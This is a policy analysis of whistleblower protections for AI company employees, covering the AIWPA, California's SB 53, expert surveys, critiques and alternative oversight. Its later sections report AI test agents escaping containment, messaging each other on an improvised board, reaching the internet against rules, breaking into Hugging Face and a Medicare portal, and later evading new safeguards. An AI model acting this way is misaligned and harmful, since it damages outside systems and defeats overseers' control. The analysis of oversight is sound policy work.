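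*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places whistleblowers within a wider system of checks. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and it appeared three months before he signed SB 53. It found that AI companies were opaque about matters such as their security practices and their testing before release. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and other people can check it through means that include whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations. The report takes no position on any particular bill, so it supports the principle of clear protections more than it supports the AIWPA or SB 53.

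Governments could learn about risks in other ways, such as mandatory audits and incident reports. Bullock and Arnold pointed out in June 2025 that the United States required almost none of this, and they thought it was unlikely to do so soon. California's SB 53 has since introduced some of these requirements. They make whistleblowers less essential as a source of basic facts, but also give them new documents to check. Companies write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, and an outsider may have no way of knowing that one of them leaves out an embarrassing test result.

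Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to remain important however much information governments collect. They point to securities trading, where the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion even though companies already have extensive disclosure duties. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, add that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figures come from a 2018 law review article, and fraud may be a poor guide to dangers that employees themselves are still trying to understand.

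Insiders clearly know more than outsiders, but their knowledge prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Ganz and Koch want stronger laws and consider it "equally important" to have an agency with the power to respond. They recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have access to technical experts and meet fixed deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback. EU law sets these deadlines at seven days and three months. Without deadlines, they argue, insiders tend to assume that nothing will happen, a belief Ganz and Koch call "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing".

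If they are right, a ban on retaliation removes only the smaller obstacle. The AIWPA would protect people who report dangers but would not give any agency new powers to deal with those dangers.

### Dangers that break no law

Laws that protect only reports of violations work well when legislators have already banned the worst conduct, but in AI they mostly haven't, as the *Right to Warn* signatories complained. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals, and a routine safety evaluation finds that, with some jailbreaking, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators believe these attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to bypass, releases the model, and publicly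 misrepresents the test results.

Bullock and Arnold think a creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, because some American criminal laws are very broad. But an employee deciding whether to warn an agency before a disaster cannot count on that.

SB 53 has narrowed the gap since they wrote, but the attacks in their example would do far less damage than its threshold requires, and human hackers would probably be directing them. The employee might have to argue instead that the company had deceived its customers, a less certain claim. The AIWPA would serve her better because it has no damage threshold and applies whether or not humans direct the attacks.

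Bullock and Arnold use the history of file sharing to argue that such gaps will keep appearing. When Napster began in 1999, nobody was sure whether its service was legal. By the time the courts had settled the question, new services were using slightly different technology. Lower courts found these lawful, and the Supreme Court did not reverse those rulings until 2005. A whistleblower law that covers dangers as well as violations can protect insiders before the courts settle such questions.

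Securities law is a poor substitute because it depends on what a company has told its investors. Wilson and colleagues observe that if a company made no public safety commitments, it could develop a very risky model and its employees would have no broken promise to report. They also propose protecting employees who tell the government that a company has broken a public commitment, even if the commitment had no legal force. That would help when a company's promises go further than the law, though it might lead companies to promise less.

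All of this is a strong argument for protecting reports of legal but dangerous conduct, but a weaker one for doing so in a law about AI, since New York already protects such reports in every industry. Ganz and Koch accept that their recommendations could go in either an AI bill or amendments to general whistleblower law. They mark only five of the recommendations as specific to AI. Two of these, compensation for lost equity and protection for workers on visas, would also be useful in other industries such as biotechnology, where companies also pay staff in shares and employ people on visas.

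Supporters of a separate law have a better argument, which is that Congress usually protects whistleblowers industry by industry. Wilson and colleagues point out that workers in aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining have their own whistleblower laws. If Congress is unlikely to pass a general law for private employees, AI workers who wait for one may wait a long time. This practical argument would be much weaker if Congress took up broader reform.

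### A rule that costs little

Most proposals to regulate AI have to specify which tests a company must run or how safe a model must be, and experts often disagree about both. A ban on retaliation avoids these questions. Bullock and Arnold say that a law like the AIWPA "imposes no affirmative obligations" on companies, which could keep developing and selling the same products. To comply, they would only have to not retaliate against people who had lawfully reported a problem. In earlier comments on the California report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*), Bullock and Arnold (2025) described whistleblower protections as "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions".

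Proponents of dedicated protections note that even some people wary of regulation that might slow innovation have responded favourably to AI whistleblower bills such as SB 53. They cite Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the policy writer Dean Ball.

If protections really impose so little burden, their supporters don't have to prove that the protections would prevent many disasters, because one useful warning might justify decades of minor inconvenience. Bullock and Arnold accordingly claim only that the protections are "plausibly useful" for getting governments the information they need.

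But stronger protections place a greater burden on companies. SB 53 already makes large frontier developers run internal reporting channels. Ganz and Koch would go much further, adding revenue-based fines, the 90-day presumption of retaliation, and criminal penalties for individual managers who retaliate. A company facing all this would probably consult its lawyers before dismissing anyone who had recently raised a concern, even if it had good reasons for the dismissal. These measures may be justified, but supporters can't defend them by pointing out how little the AIWPA requires.

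Supporters also try to limit the risks by restricting who may receive a report. Bullock and Arnold worry that a very broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors, and they think the AIWPA sensibly avoids this by not protecting disclosures to journalists and watchdog groups.

Supporters of dedicated protections differ on whether they should cover public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting it as a last resort. Ganz and Koch both worked on that proposal, but they decline to recommend such protection in their own guide because they consider it unprecedented.

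The AIWPA's low cost was also expected to make it easy to pass. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support from both parties and little opposition from industry. They warned that passing any federal law is difficult, and a year and a half later Congress had still not passed the AIWPA.

### How managers might respond

Whistleblower protections could prevent harm even if nobody ever used them. Suppose a manager wants to release a model before the security team has finished testing it. If everyone on the team knows that the company cannot lawfully punish them for telling the authorities, the manager has to consider that someone might report the release, and may decide it is easier to finish the tests than to explain later why the company skipped them.

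Wilson and colleagues argue that protections can push a whole industry towards openness and compliance with the law. They also expect companies to correct more problems internally, to avoid the expense and embarrassment of a public disclosure. This works only if employees can also report problems outside the company. Otherwise, a manager can safely ignore an internal complaint.

The deterrence argument is weaker when the danger is legal. If a company has broken no law, the official who receives a report may have no power to stop it, and managers who know this have less to fear. They might still worry about a congressional hearing, or about a future lawsuit in which the report would be evidence that the company had known of the danger. These are weaker threats than a fine or an order to withdraw a model, so deterrence probably works best where the law also places duties on developers. Deterrence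 is also difficult to measure, since a manager who postpones a release rarely records that she did it for fear of a whistleblower.

Deterrence also depends on employees being willing to speak. Wilson and colleagues quote three AI employees from an anonymous survey, and dedicated protections would help them to different degrees. One had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A clear law might well change that person's mind, particularly if companies had to tell staff about their rights, as Wilson and colleagues recommend.

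Another employee thought anonymously telling journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. This suggests a benefit for companies, since some employees who now see the press as their best option might go to a regulator instead.

A third person expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, but did not expect to be fired. The law would probably help this person least. An employee can challenge a dismissal in court, but it is much harder to prove that colleagues stopped inviting her to important meetings because of something she reported.

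The quotations show that such fears exist, but Wilson and colleagues do not say how many employees answered the survey or how many shared these views.

### What experts thought in 2024

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked a broader group of experts whether whistleblower protections would reduce the risks from AI. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 responded, from fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk if AI companies adopted it. The survey defined whistleblower protections as policies that let people report concerns safely, without retaliation or restrictive agreements.

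| Risk | Agreed that whistleblower protections would reduce it | Of whom strongly agreed (share of all respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 72% | 45% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 75% | 51% |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | 66% | 39% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 70% | 42% |

Whistleblower protections compared well with most of the alternatives. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, they tied for tenth among the 27 measures in overall agreement but came second in strong agreement, behind the reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information. Ninety-one percent of respondents agreed that this measure would help. The survey had no separate category for cyberattacks, although some of the worst attacks would disrupt critical sectors.

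Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it. The results depend heavily on these assumptions, which remove many of the reasons to doubt that a whistleblower law would work. An expert could agree with the survey statement and still expect the AIWPA to achieve little, because no agency has the staff or authority to follow up on the reports.

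The experts were also judging a company policy, not a statute that lets a dismissed employee sue. The closest equivalent in current law is probably SB 53's requirement for internal reporting channels. The survey did not cover whether a law specific to AI would work better than an amendment to general whistleblower law. Strong agreement may also mean only that an expert was sure the policy would have some effect, not that she expected a large one.

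The sample was small and came mostly from outside the industry. About 41% of respondents worked in academia and 39% for non-profits. Only six people (7.9%) worked in industry and so would be more likely to know how managers treat employees who raise concerns. Three-quarters of the experts approached did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in regulation. Three of the six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. A fourth, Rishi Bommasani, was later a lead writer of the California report, so the two documents are not fully independent.

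Even under these favourable assumptions, 21 of the 76 respondents did not agree that whistleblower protections would effectively reduce disruption of critical sectors, and 19 did not agree that they would effectively reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These groups include people who were neutral or said they did not know, as well as those who disagreed.

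## The case against dedicated protections

Hardly anyone argues in public that AI companies should be free to punish employees who report dangers. Most arguments against dedicated protections come from related disputes, such as business complaints about the SEC's whistleblower programme and opposition to broader AI safety bills. One of the sharpest critics is a whistleblower lawyer who supports the protections but worries that legislators will pass nothing else. Critics also worry about leaked secrets, mistaken reports and employees who report dangers for money or to protect their jobs.

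Whistleblower clauses are often part of broader AI bills, so people who oppose a bill may not oppose its whistleblower clause. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had such a clause, but the main objections were to other parts of the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers.

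Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The White House objected to the whole bill and may have had no view on the right to sue.

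Companies may dislike the AIWPA despite the lack of public opposition. A company that opposed it openly would look as if it had something to hide, and it can ask legislators for narrower wording instead. The late removal of contractors from SB 53 suggests that somebody wanted narrower protections.

### Grassley's attempt in the Senate

In late September 2026, shortly before a recess, Grassley tried to pass the AIWPA by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Party leaders usually check with every senator's office beforehand, so an objection may never be made on the floor. Legal 500 reports the attempt and says the bill is still pending, but doesn't say who objected, if anyone, or why. A senator might have disliked the bill, wanted a committee to examine it first, or held it up to gain something else. The failed attempt is therefore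 very little evidence of how many senators oppose the AIWPA.

The bill had also made little progress through the regular committee process. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill is before the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, a fellow Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged Cassidy to support the bill. One of those groups, the National Whistleblower Center, has said the bill is stalled in committee.

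The AIWPA was one of several AI measures that made no headway in the Senate that month, and some of the others did meet open objections. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch", but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Talks on a wider bipartisan bill had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

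The Senate can take up a whistleblower bill without objection. It did so in April 2026, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo, with a bill to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, from reprisals ordered by federal employees. But that bill had already been through committee, and it concerned federal contracting, which is far less contentious than AI.

### Whether existing law and company channels are enough

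Employers' groups argued for relying on company channels when the SEC was writing the rules for its Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme in 2010 and 2011. The US Chamber of Commerce and many companies wanted employees to report problems internally before, or at the same time as, they went to the SEC. They feared that employees would otherwise bypass the compliance departments that companies had spent years building. The SEC declined to require internal reporting, but it counts such reporting in a whistleblower's favour when setting a reward.

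The argument has some force in AI. An engineer's colleagues probably understand a model better than any regulator, and can sometimes fix a problem the same day. An internal report also keeps dangerous technical details inside the company. If internal reporting works well, a regulator may have little to add.

But outsiders can't easily tell how well these channels work. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the scandal over its exit papers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it rated to have published its full whistleblowing policy. That year Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, began campaigning for the others to publish theirs, along with evidence of how their systems work in practice.

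Other companies had published promises or partial descriptions by then:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.
- xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 said that employees had whistleblower protections when they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.
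- Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. As listed companies, they must also give employees a confidential way to complain about accounting, but this requirement has nothing to do with dangerous models.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy shows outsiders whom it covers and who investigates a complaint about the chief executive, but not whether anyone acts on complaints. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times article of 29 September about staff who told OpenAI's executives that the company was supervising its model tests poorly. The executives reportedly dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If that is accurate, the employees told the right people, but those people had a reason to ignore them that a better internal channel would not have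 removed.

OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 is a harder test. She had opposed the launch of "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual content, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that because almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, it sends a message to everyone still at the company. That may be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, since her colleagues cannot check it either.

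An internal channel could not settle this dispute, because the company accused of retaliation runs it, but general law might. If she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children online, section 1102.5 would cover her report. California's general law already uses the rules of proof that supporters of the AIWPA want, and SB 497 might also give her a presumption of retaliation, since she lost her job within weeks.

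If she thought the launch was dangerous but legal, section 1102.5 would not help her. SB 53 would not help either, because exposing children to sexual content is not a catastrophic risk under that law. The AIWPA might, but OpenAI could argue that it had responded appropriately to the danger, for instance by checking users' ages. So the existing dedicated law would add nothing for her, and the proposed one might not add much. Extending section 1102.5 to cover dangers would probably help her more than either.

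The case also shows a drawback of stronger protections. If a male employee suffered discrimination, OpenAI had a duty to deal with it, and he deserved protection too. A strong presumption of retaliation could make a company hesitate to discipline a manager who had recently raised a safety concern. Courts can still weigh the evidence of misconduct, but a company has to decide whether to discipline the manager long before a court hears the case.

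Company channels and general law handle many problems well, but they don't protect the tester in the earlier example. She reports a danger to an agency after her managers decide to ignore it, and the danger breaks no law. Critics who think existing law is sufficient need to explain why she should have no protection, or accept that general law needs a clause that protects people who report such dangers.

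### Writing definitions too early

Paul objected to the kill-switch bill, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. A critic could make much the same argument against the AIWPA, though Paul was not talking about that bill.

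A special statute has to define AI, the people it covers and the dangers they may report, and any of these definitions could become outdated. SB 53 identifies frontier developers by the amount of computation they use for training. If companies learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, some of their employees will fall outside the law. The AIWPA defines a security vulnerability mainly as one that could let somebody acquire advanced AI, for example by theft. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without anybody having to steal a model. An employee who foresaw the attack would have had to rely on the bill's less certain wording about dangers.

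Bad definitions can also mislead employees. An employee who reads that a dedicated law protects warnings about weapons and cyberattacks may conclude that warnings about anything else are unprotected, even where a general law covers them.

However, a mistake in a whistleblower law usually does less harm than a mistake in a law about how to build AI. A law that defined a kill switch badly might force companies to redesign useful products, while a whistleblower law that defined reportable dangers too narrowly would leave some insiders unprotected, as they are now. Legislators can also avoid much of the problem by using the "substantial and specific danger" standard, which courts have long applied to federal employees and which does not depend on how a technology works.

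Paul's example about doctors does have a parallel in the AIWPA, whose definition of an employer is not limited to AI companies. A hospital or bank that merely uses AI could face claims under the bill. That may be desirable, since hospitals can use AI dangerously, but Congress should choose it deliberately. Congress could also require regular reviews of the definitions. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year, starting in 2027, whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating.

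Waiting a few more years might produce better definitions, but it would not help the insiders who know about dangers today. Insiders have already had to decide what to report without the AIWPA since its sponsors introduced it in May 2025.

### Secrecy and candour inside companies

Whistleblower laws could also make companies more secretive. If a manager expects that anyone who reads a worrying test result might send it to a regulator, she may share it with five people instead of fifty. Those five may discuss it by phone and write down as little as possible, in case a court later asks for their messages. Colleagues who could have spotted an error in the test, or a way to fix the model, would never hear about the result.

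A company might even avoid testing for dangers. Under the AIWPA, much depends on whether a company failed to respond appropriately to a danger. A company that has never looked for one has less to respond to, and its employees have less to report. SB 53 creates another bad incentive because it protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain risks. A company that wanted fewer protected employees could give those responsibilities to fewer people. General whistleblower laws avoid this problem by protecting employees whatever their job.

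It is hard to say how often any of this would happen, because AI companies have other reasons to restrict information. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited staff access to sensitive projects amid fears of foreign spying. If a company restricted access to its test results after Congress passed the AIWPA, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was guarding against spies, competitors or whistleblowers.

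There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. Employees who fear retaliation are already less candid, and protection might make them more willing to disagree with a manager. A company that hides a test result from its security team will find it harder to fix any problem it reveals, and may pay far more later if the model causes a disaster. Secrecy can also prompt reports, because an employee who suddenly loses access to test results may suspect the company is hiding something.

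A law that protected employees only when they went to a regulator, as Dodd-Frank does, would give a careful employee a reason to skip her manager and go straight to the agency. Managers would then be right to worry about every conversation. The AIWPA also protects internal reports, but its wording about failing to respond may leave the first conversation unprotected. Companies should want to encourage that conversation most, so removing the wording would help them as well as whistleblowers.

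Even with whistleblower protections, companies would have a reason to avoid looking for dangers. Whistleblower law can't fix that, because it depends on somebody already knowing about the problem, but a separate duty to test models could.

### Whistleblowing in place of regulation

Some people who want stricter regulation fear that whistleblower protections will become a substitute for it. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, makes this argument in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025). She testified in favour of a Colorado bill that would have stopped employers from punishing people who raised reasonable concerns about AI and public safety. She supports such protections but objects to adopting them while giving up on regulating the technology itself.

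Alexander traces the approach to the COVID-19 pandemic. Colorado could not write safety rules fast enough to keep up, so it protected workers who spoke up about unsafe conditions. Legislators then applied the same idea to AI in bills in Colorado, California, New York and Illinois, and later in the AIWPA.

One of Alexander's two main concerns is fairness. Whistleblowing is already hard, and it would become harder if a few employees were the only obstacle to companies that had invested more than $100 billion in building AI products quickly. The other is political. A legislator who has voted to protect whistleblowers can claim to have done something about AI, and may feel less pressure to pass rules on testing or release. When she wrote in June 2025, Congress was considering both the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation.

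The worry about fairness is convincing. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may lose friends and future jobs even if the law protects her current job, and the agency she tells may have no power to act.

The political prediction, that protections would weaken the demand for regulation, has held up less well. Congress dropped the ten-year ban in July 2025 without passing the AIWPA. California passed protections and safety duties together in SB 53. Obernolte sponsors the AIWPA in the House but also wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November 2026 Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt risk-management frameworks. Protections could still weaken the demand for regulation in some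 cases, but legislators who support one often support the other.

Combining whistleblower protections with rules for AI companies in one bill also risks losing the protections if the bill fails. Utah's proposed right to sue for whistleblowers failed with the rest of HB 286, whereas a separate whistleblower bill might have survived. Alexander says an effective system needs both protections and clear rules, but legislators could pass them separately.

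### What other kinds of oversight would catch

If whistleblowing should not be the only safeguard, the alternatives matter. Governments and companies are already trying several.

Independent audits have made the most progress. In September 2026, California created systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues' September roundup. The same month, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that commits participating companies to external audits. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have made audits compulsory for the largest developers, and Lau and colleagues put its maximum penalty for non-compliance at $1 million a day.

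Embedded evaluators are outside experts with continuing access to a company's systems, so they can watch its work instead of inspecting it once or twice a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them this access in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Lau and colleagues note that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no similar commitments.

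Mandatory incident reports, which SB 53 already requires, make a company tell the government when something has gone wrong.

Audits and embedded evaluators are too new in AI to have much of a track record, so the table compares what each would likely catch, given the information it relies on.

| Failure | Whistleblowing | Independent audits | Incident reports | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
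| Managers ignore staff warnings to meet a deadline | Likely to catch it, if staff dare to report | May miss it if nobody wrote the warnings down | Miss it until an incident occurs | May catch it if staff talk to them |
| A company leaves a bad test result out of its published documents | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it, with access to the original results | Usually miss it | Likely to catch it |
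| Nobody at the company has noticed that a model is dangerous | Misses it | May catch it if auditors run their own tests | Catch it only after an incident | May catch it with their own tests |
| A model breaks into an outside system during testing | Useful if the company hides the break-in | Probably find it late | Should catch it, if the company notices and obeys the law | May catch it quickly |
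| An auditor or evaluator overlooks problems to keep a client | May catch it | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |

Whistleblowers are most useful when a company knows about a problem and wants to hide it. Suppose a manager gives an auditor a summary that omits a tester's results on biological weapons. The auditor may approve the model in good faith, but the tester can say which results are missing.

A whistleblower cannot report a danger that she and her colleagues have overlooked. An outside evaluator who knows more about biology, or who tries different prompts, has a better chance of finding it. Evaluators can also keep looking when no employee is unhappy enough to complain or willing to risk her career.

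Incident reports give regulators comparable information about many companies, which can reveal patterns that no single employee would see. But companies file them after the event, and may decide that an embarrassing failure does not meet the legal definition of an incident. An employee who disagrees could then report the company for breaking the law.

Investigations have a similar weakness, because somebody first has to tell investigators which documents are worth requesting. A subpoena can then force a company to hand over documents that no employee could safely copy. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The agency knew what to ask for because the companies had already disclosed several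 such incidents.

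## Whether a report could prevent a cyberattack, a bioweapon or a failure in a critical sector

For a report to prevent harm, an insider must notice something, recognise that it is dangerous and report it. The recipient must then understand the report and get it to someone with the power to act, who must act before the harm occurs.

The chance of prevention is the chance of noticing the problem multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of six steps had an 80% chance, the chance of prevention would be about 26%. If fear of dismissal cut the chance of a report to 40%, the chance of prevention would fall to 13%, and a law that removed the fear would double it. But if the report also had only a 10% chance of reaching anyone with the power to act, the same law would raise the chance of prevention from 1.6% to 3.3%. Nobody knows the real numbers,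 but a ban on retaliation mainly makes people more willing to report, so it adds little to the chance of prevention if the other steps are unlikely to succeed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, so it is largely the company's own account.

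| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training start exchanging messages and then reach the internet, both against the rules | A team inside OpenAI sees some of this in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage | Security leaders, who do not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
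| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI's testing and security staff |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, apparently |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents with the intrusion | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

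OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while investigating the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

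People inside OpenAI noticed the warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, and the main failure came after that. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The team that saw the agents' behaviour in May was apparently not the group handling the incident in July, whose leaders did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board.

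The responders on 27 June worked out that the agents were communicating through an improvised board, but still advised that the test could continue. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were afraid to advise stopping it. They seem to have misjudged how serious the behaviour was. A whistleblower law would not have corrected that, though clearer internal rules might have. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test.

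### The warnings that executives received

Fear of retaliation may have mattered more in the case of the warnings about testing. Two employees emailed these warnings months before the break-in, but OpenAI's executives dismissed them and the company added no security measures in response. The details come from DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of the New York Times article of 29 September, whose reporters had seen the emails. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

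In this case the employees recognised the danger in plenty of time and reported it to people who could have acted on it that day. Those people did not act because they had a release date to meet.

The employees might have done better by going to a government agency, but the agency would have had to rely on persuasion because the US government had no general power to stop a company from testing a model. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still asking Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But an official could have asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents, and an executive who had to answer in writing might have decided that better monitoring was worth a short delay.

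The employees would also have needed to convince the official that a general complaint about monitoring pointed to a real danger, and they could not have named Hugging Face as a likely victim. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the law would have protected the employees for trying.

Still, the months of poor monitoring before the agents got loose were probably the best opportunity anyone had to prevent the break-in. If an outside report had a realistic chance of working, it was during that time.

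### How quickly a report has to work

The agents got into Hugging Face three days after regaining internet access on 8 July. Few agencies could receive a report, understand it and respond that quickly. EU rules give an authority seven days just to acknowledge receiving one.

People inside the company can act much faster. On 19 July OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. If their colleagues had made the same decision on 27 June, they would have had two weeks to spare.

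Governments can speed up their own warning channels. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper proposes a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities, along with a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. The proposal is for a government-run project, where the person receiving the warning could order the work to stop. A fast channel from a private company to an agency without that power would deliver the warning sooner, but the agency would still have to ask the company to act.

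Automated monitoring might detect problems faster than any employee. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on 29 October that it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring systems, which flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. The result is promising, but OpenAI ran the replay after months of studying what had gone wrong, and nobody knows how well the monitors would recognise a different kind of misbehaviour. Somebody also has to act on the alert. The tool that OpenAI used in June raised an alert two weeks before the attack, but the test continued.

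### What came out afterwards

Insiders did provide important evidence after the break-in about what the company had known. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate independently. But it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out the behaviour that staff had seen in May, the alert in June, and the emails to executives.

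OpenAI did not tell Congress about the emails either. On 31 August the company answered Representative Greg Casar's questions about the incident, and he and his colleagues later complained that the reply had not mentioned the warnings. The public learned of the warnings four weeks after the reply because employees had talked to a newspaper, a kind of disclosure that neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA would protect.

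Reports made after an incident can also prevent harm if they change what a company does next. A company that describes a break-in as a surprise will mostly look for technical fixes. If regulators know that executives refused a request for more monitoring, they can also ask who decides when a test is safe enough to run. That question was still urgent in September, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its newest models had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet.

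But outsiders found many of the missing facts without help from insiders. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He believes that catching this at the time could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. The researchers found no evidence that the agents got into Hugging Face's systems that month.

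### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, and the New York Times reported it on 23 September.

A report could have shortened the first delay, from June to August, only if somebody at OpenAI had noticed the access earlier. During the second delay, which lasted somewhere between ten days and six weeks, people at OpenAI knew that their agents had been inside a government health system and the government did not. An employee could have ended that delay with one message giving the date and the name of the portal. The officials who received it would have understood it immediately, and could have checked their records and closed the gap without anyone's permission.

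In this case, almost every step in the chain was strong except the report, since no insider's report is known to have played a part. An earlier report could not have undone the access in June, but it could have limited what followed, for instance by letting officials find out whether anyone else had used the same weakness.

The law gives little help to an insider in this position. Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA lists foreign governments among the bodies that may receive a protected report. She could tell an American agency and hope it would pass the message on. Even then, she might struggle to show that a past intrusion with no known victims was a continuing danger, or that the company had broken a law by staying silent.

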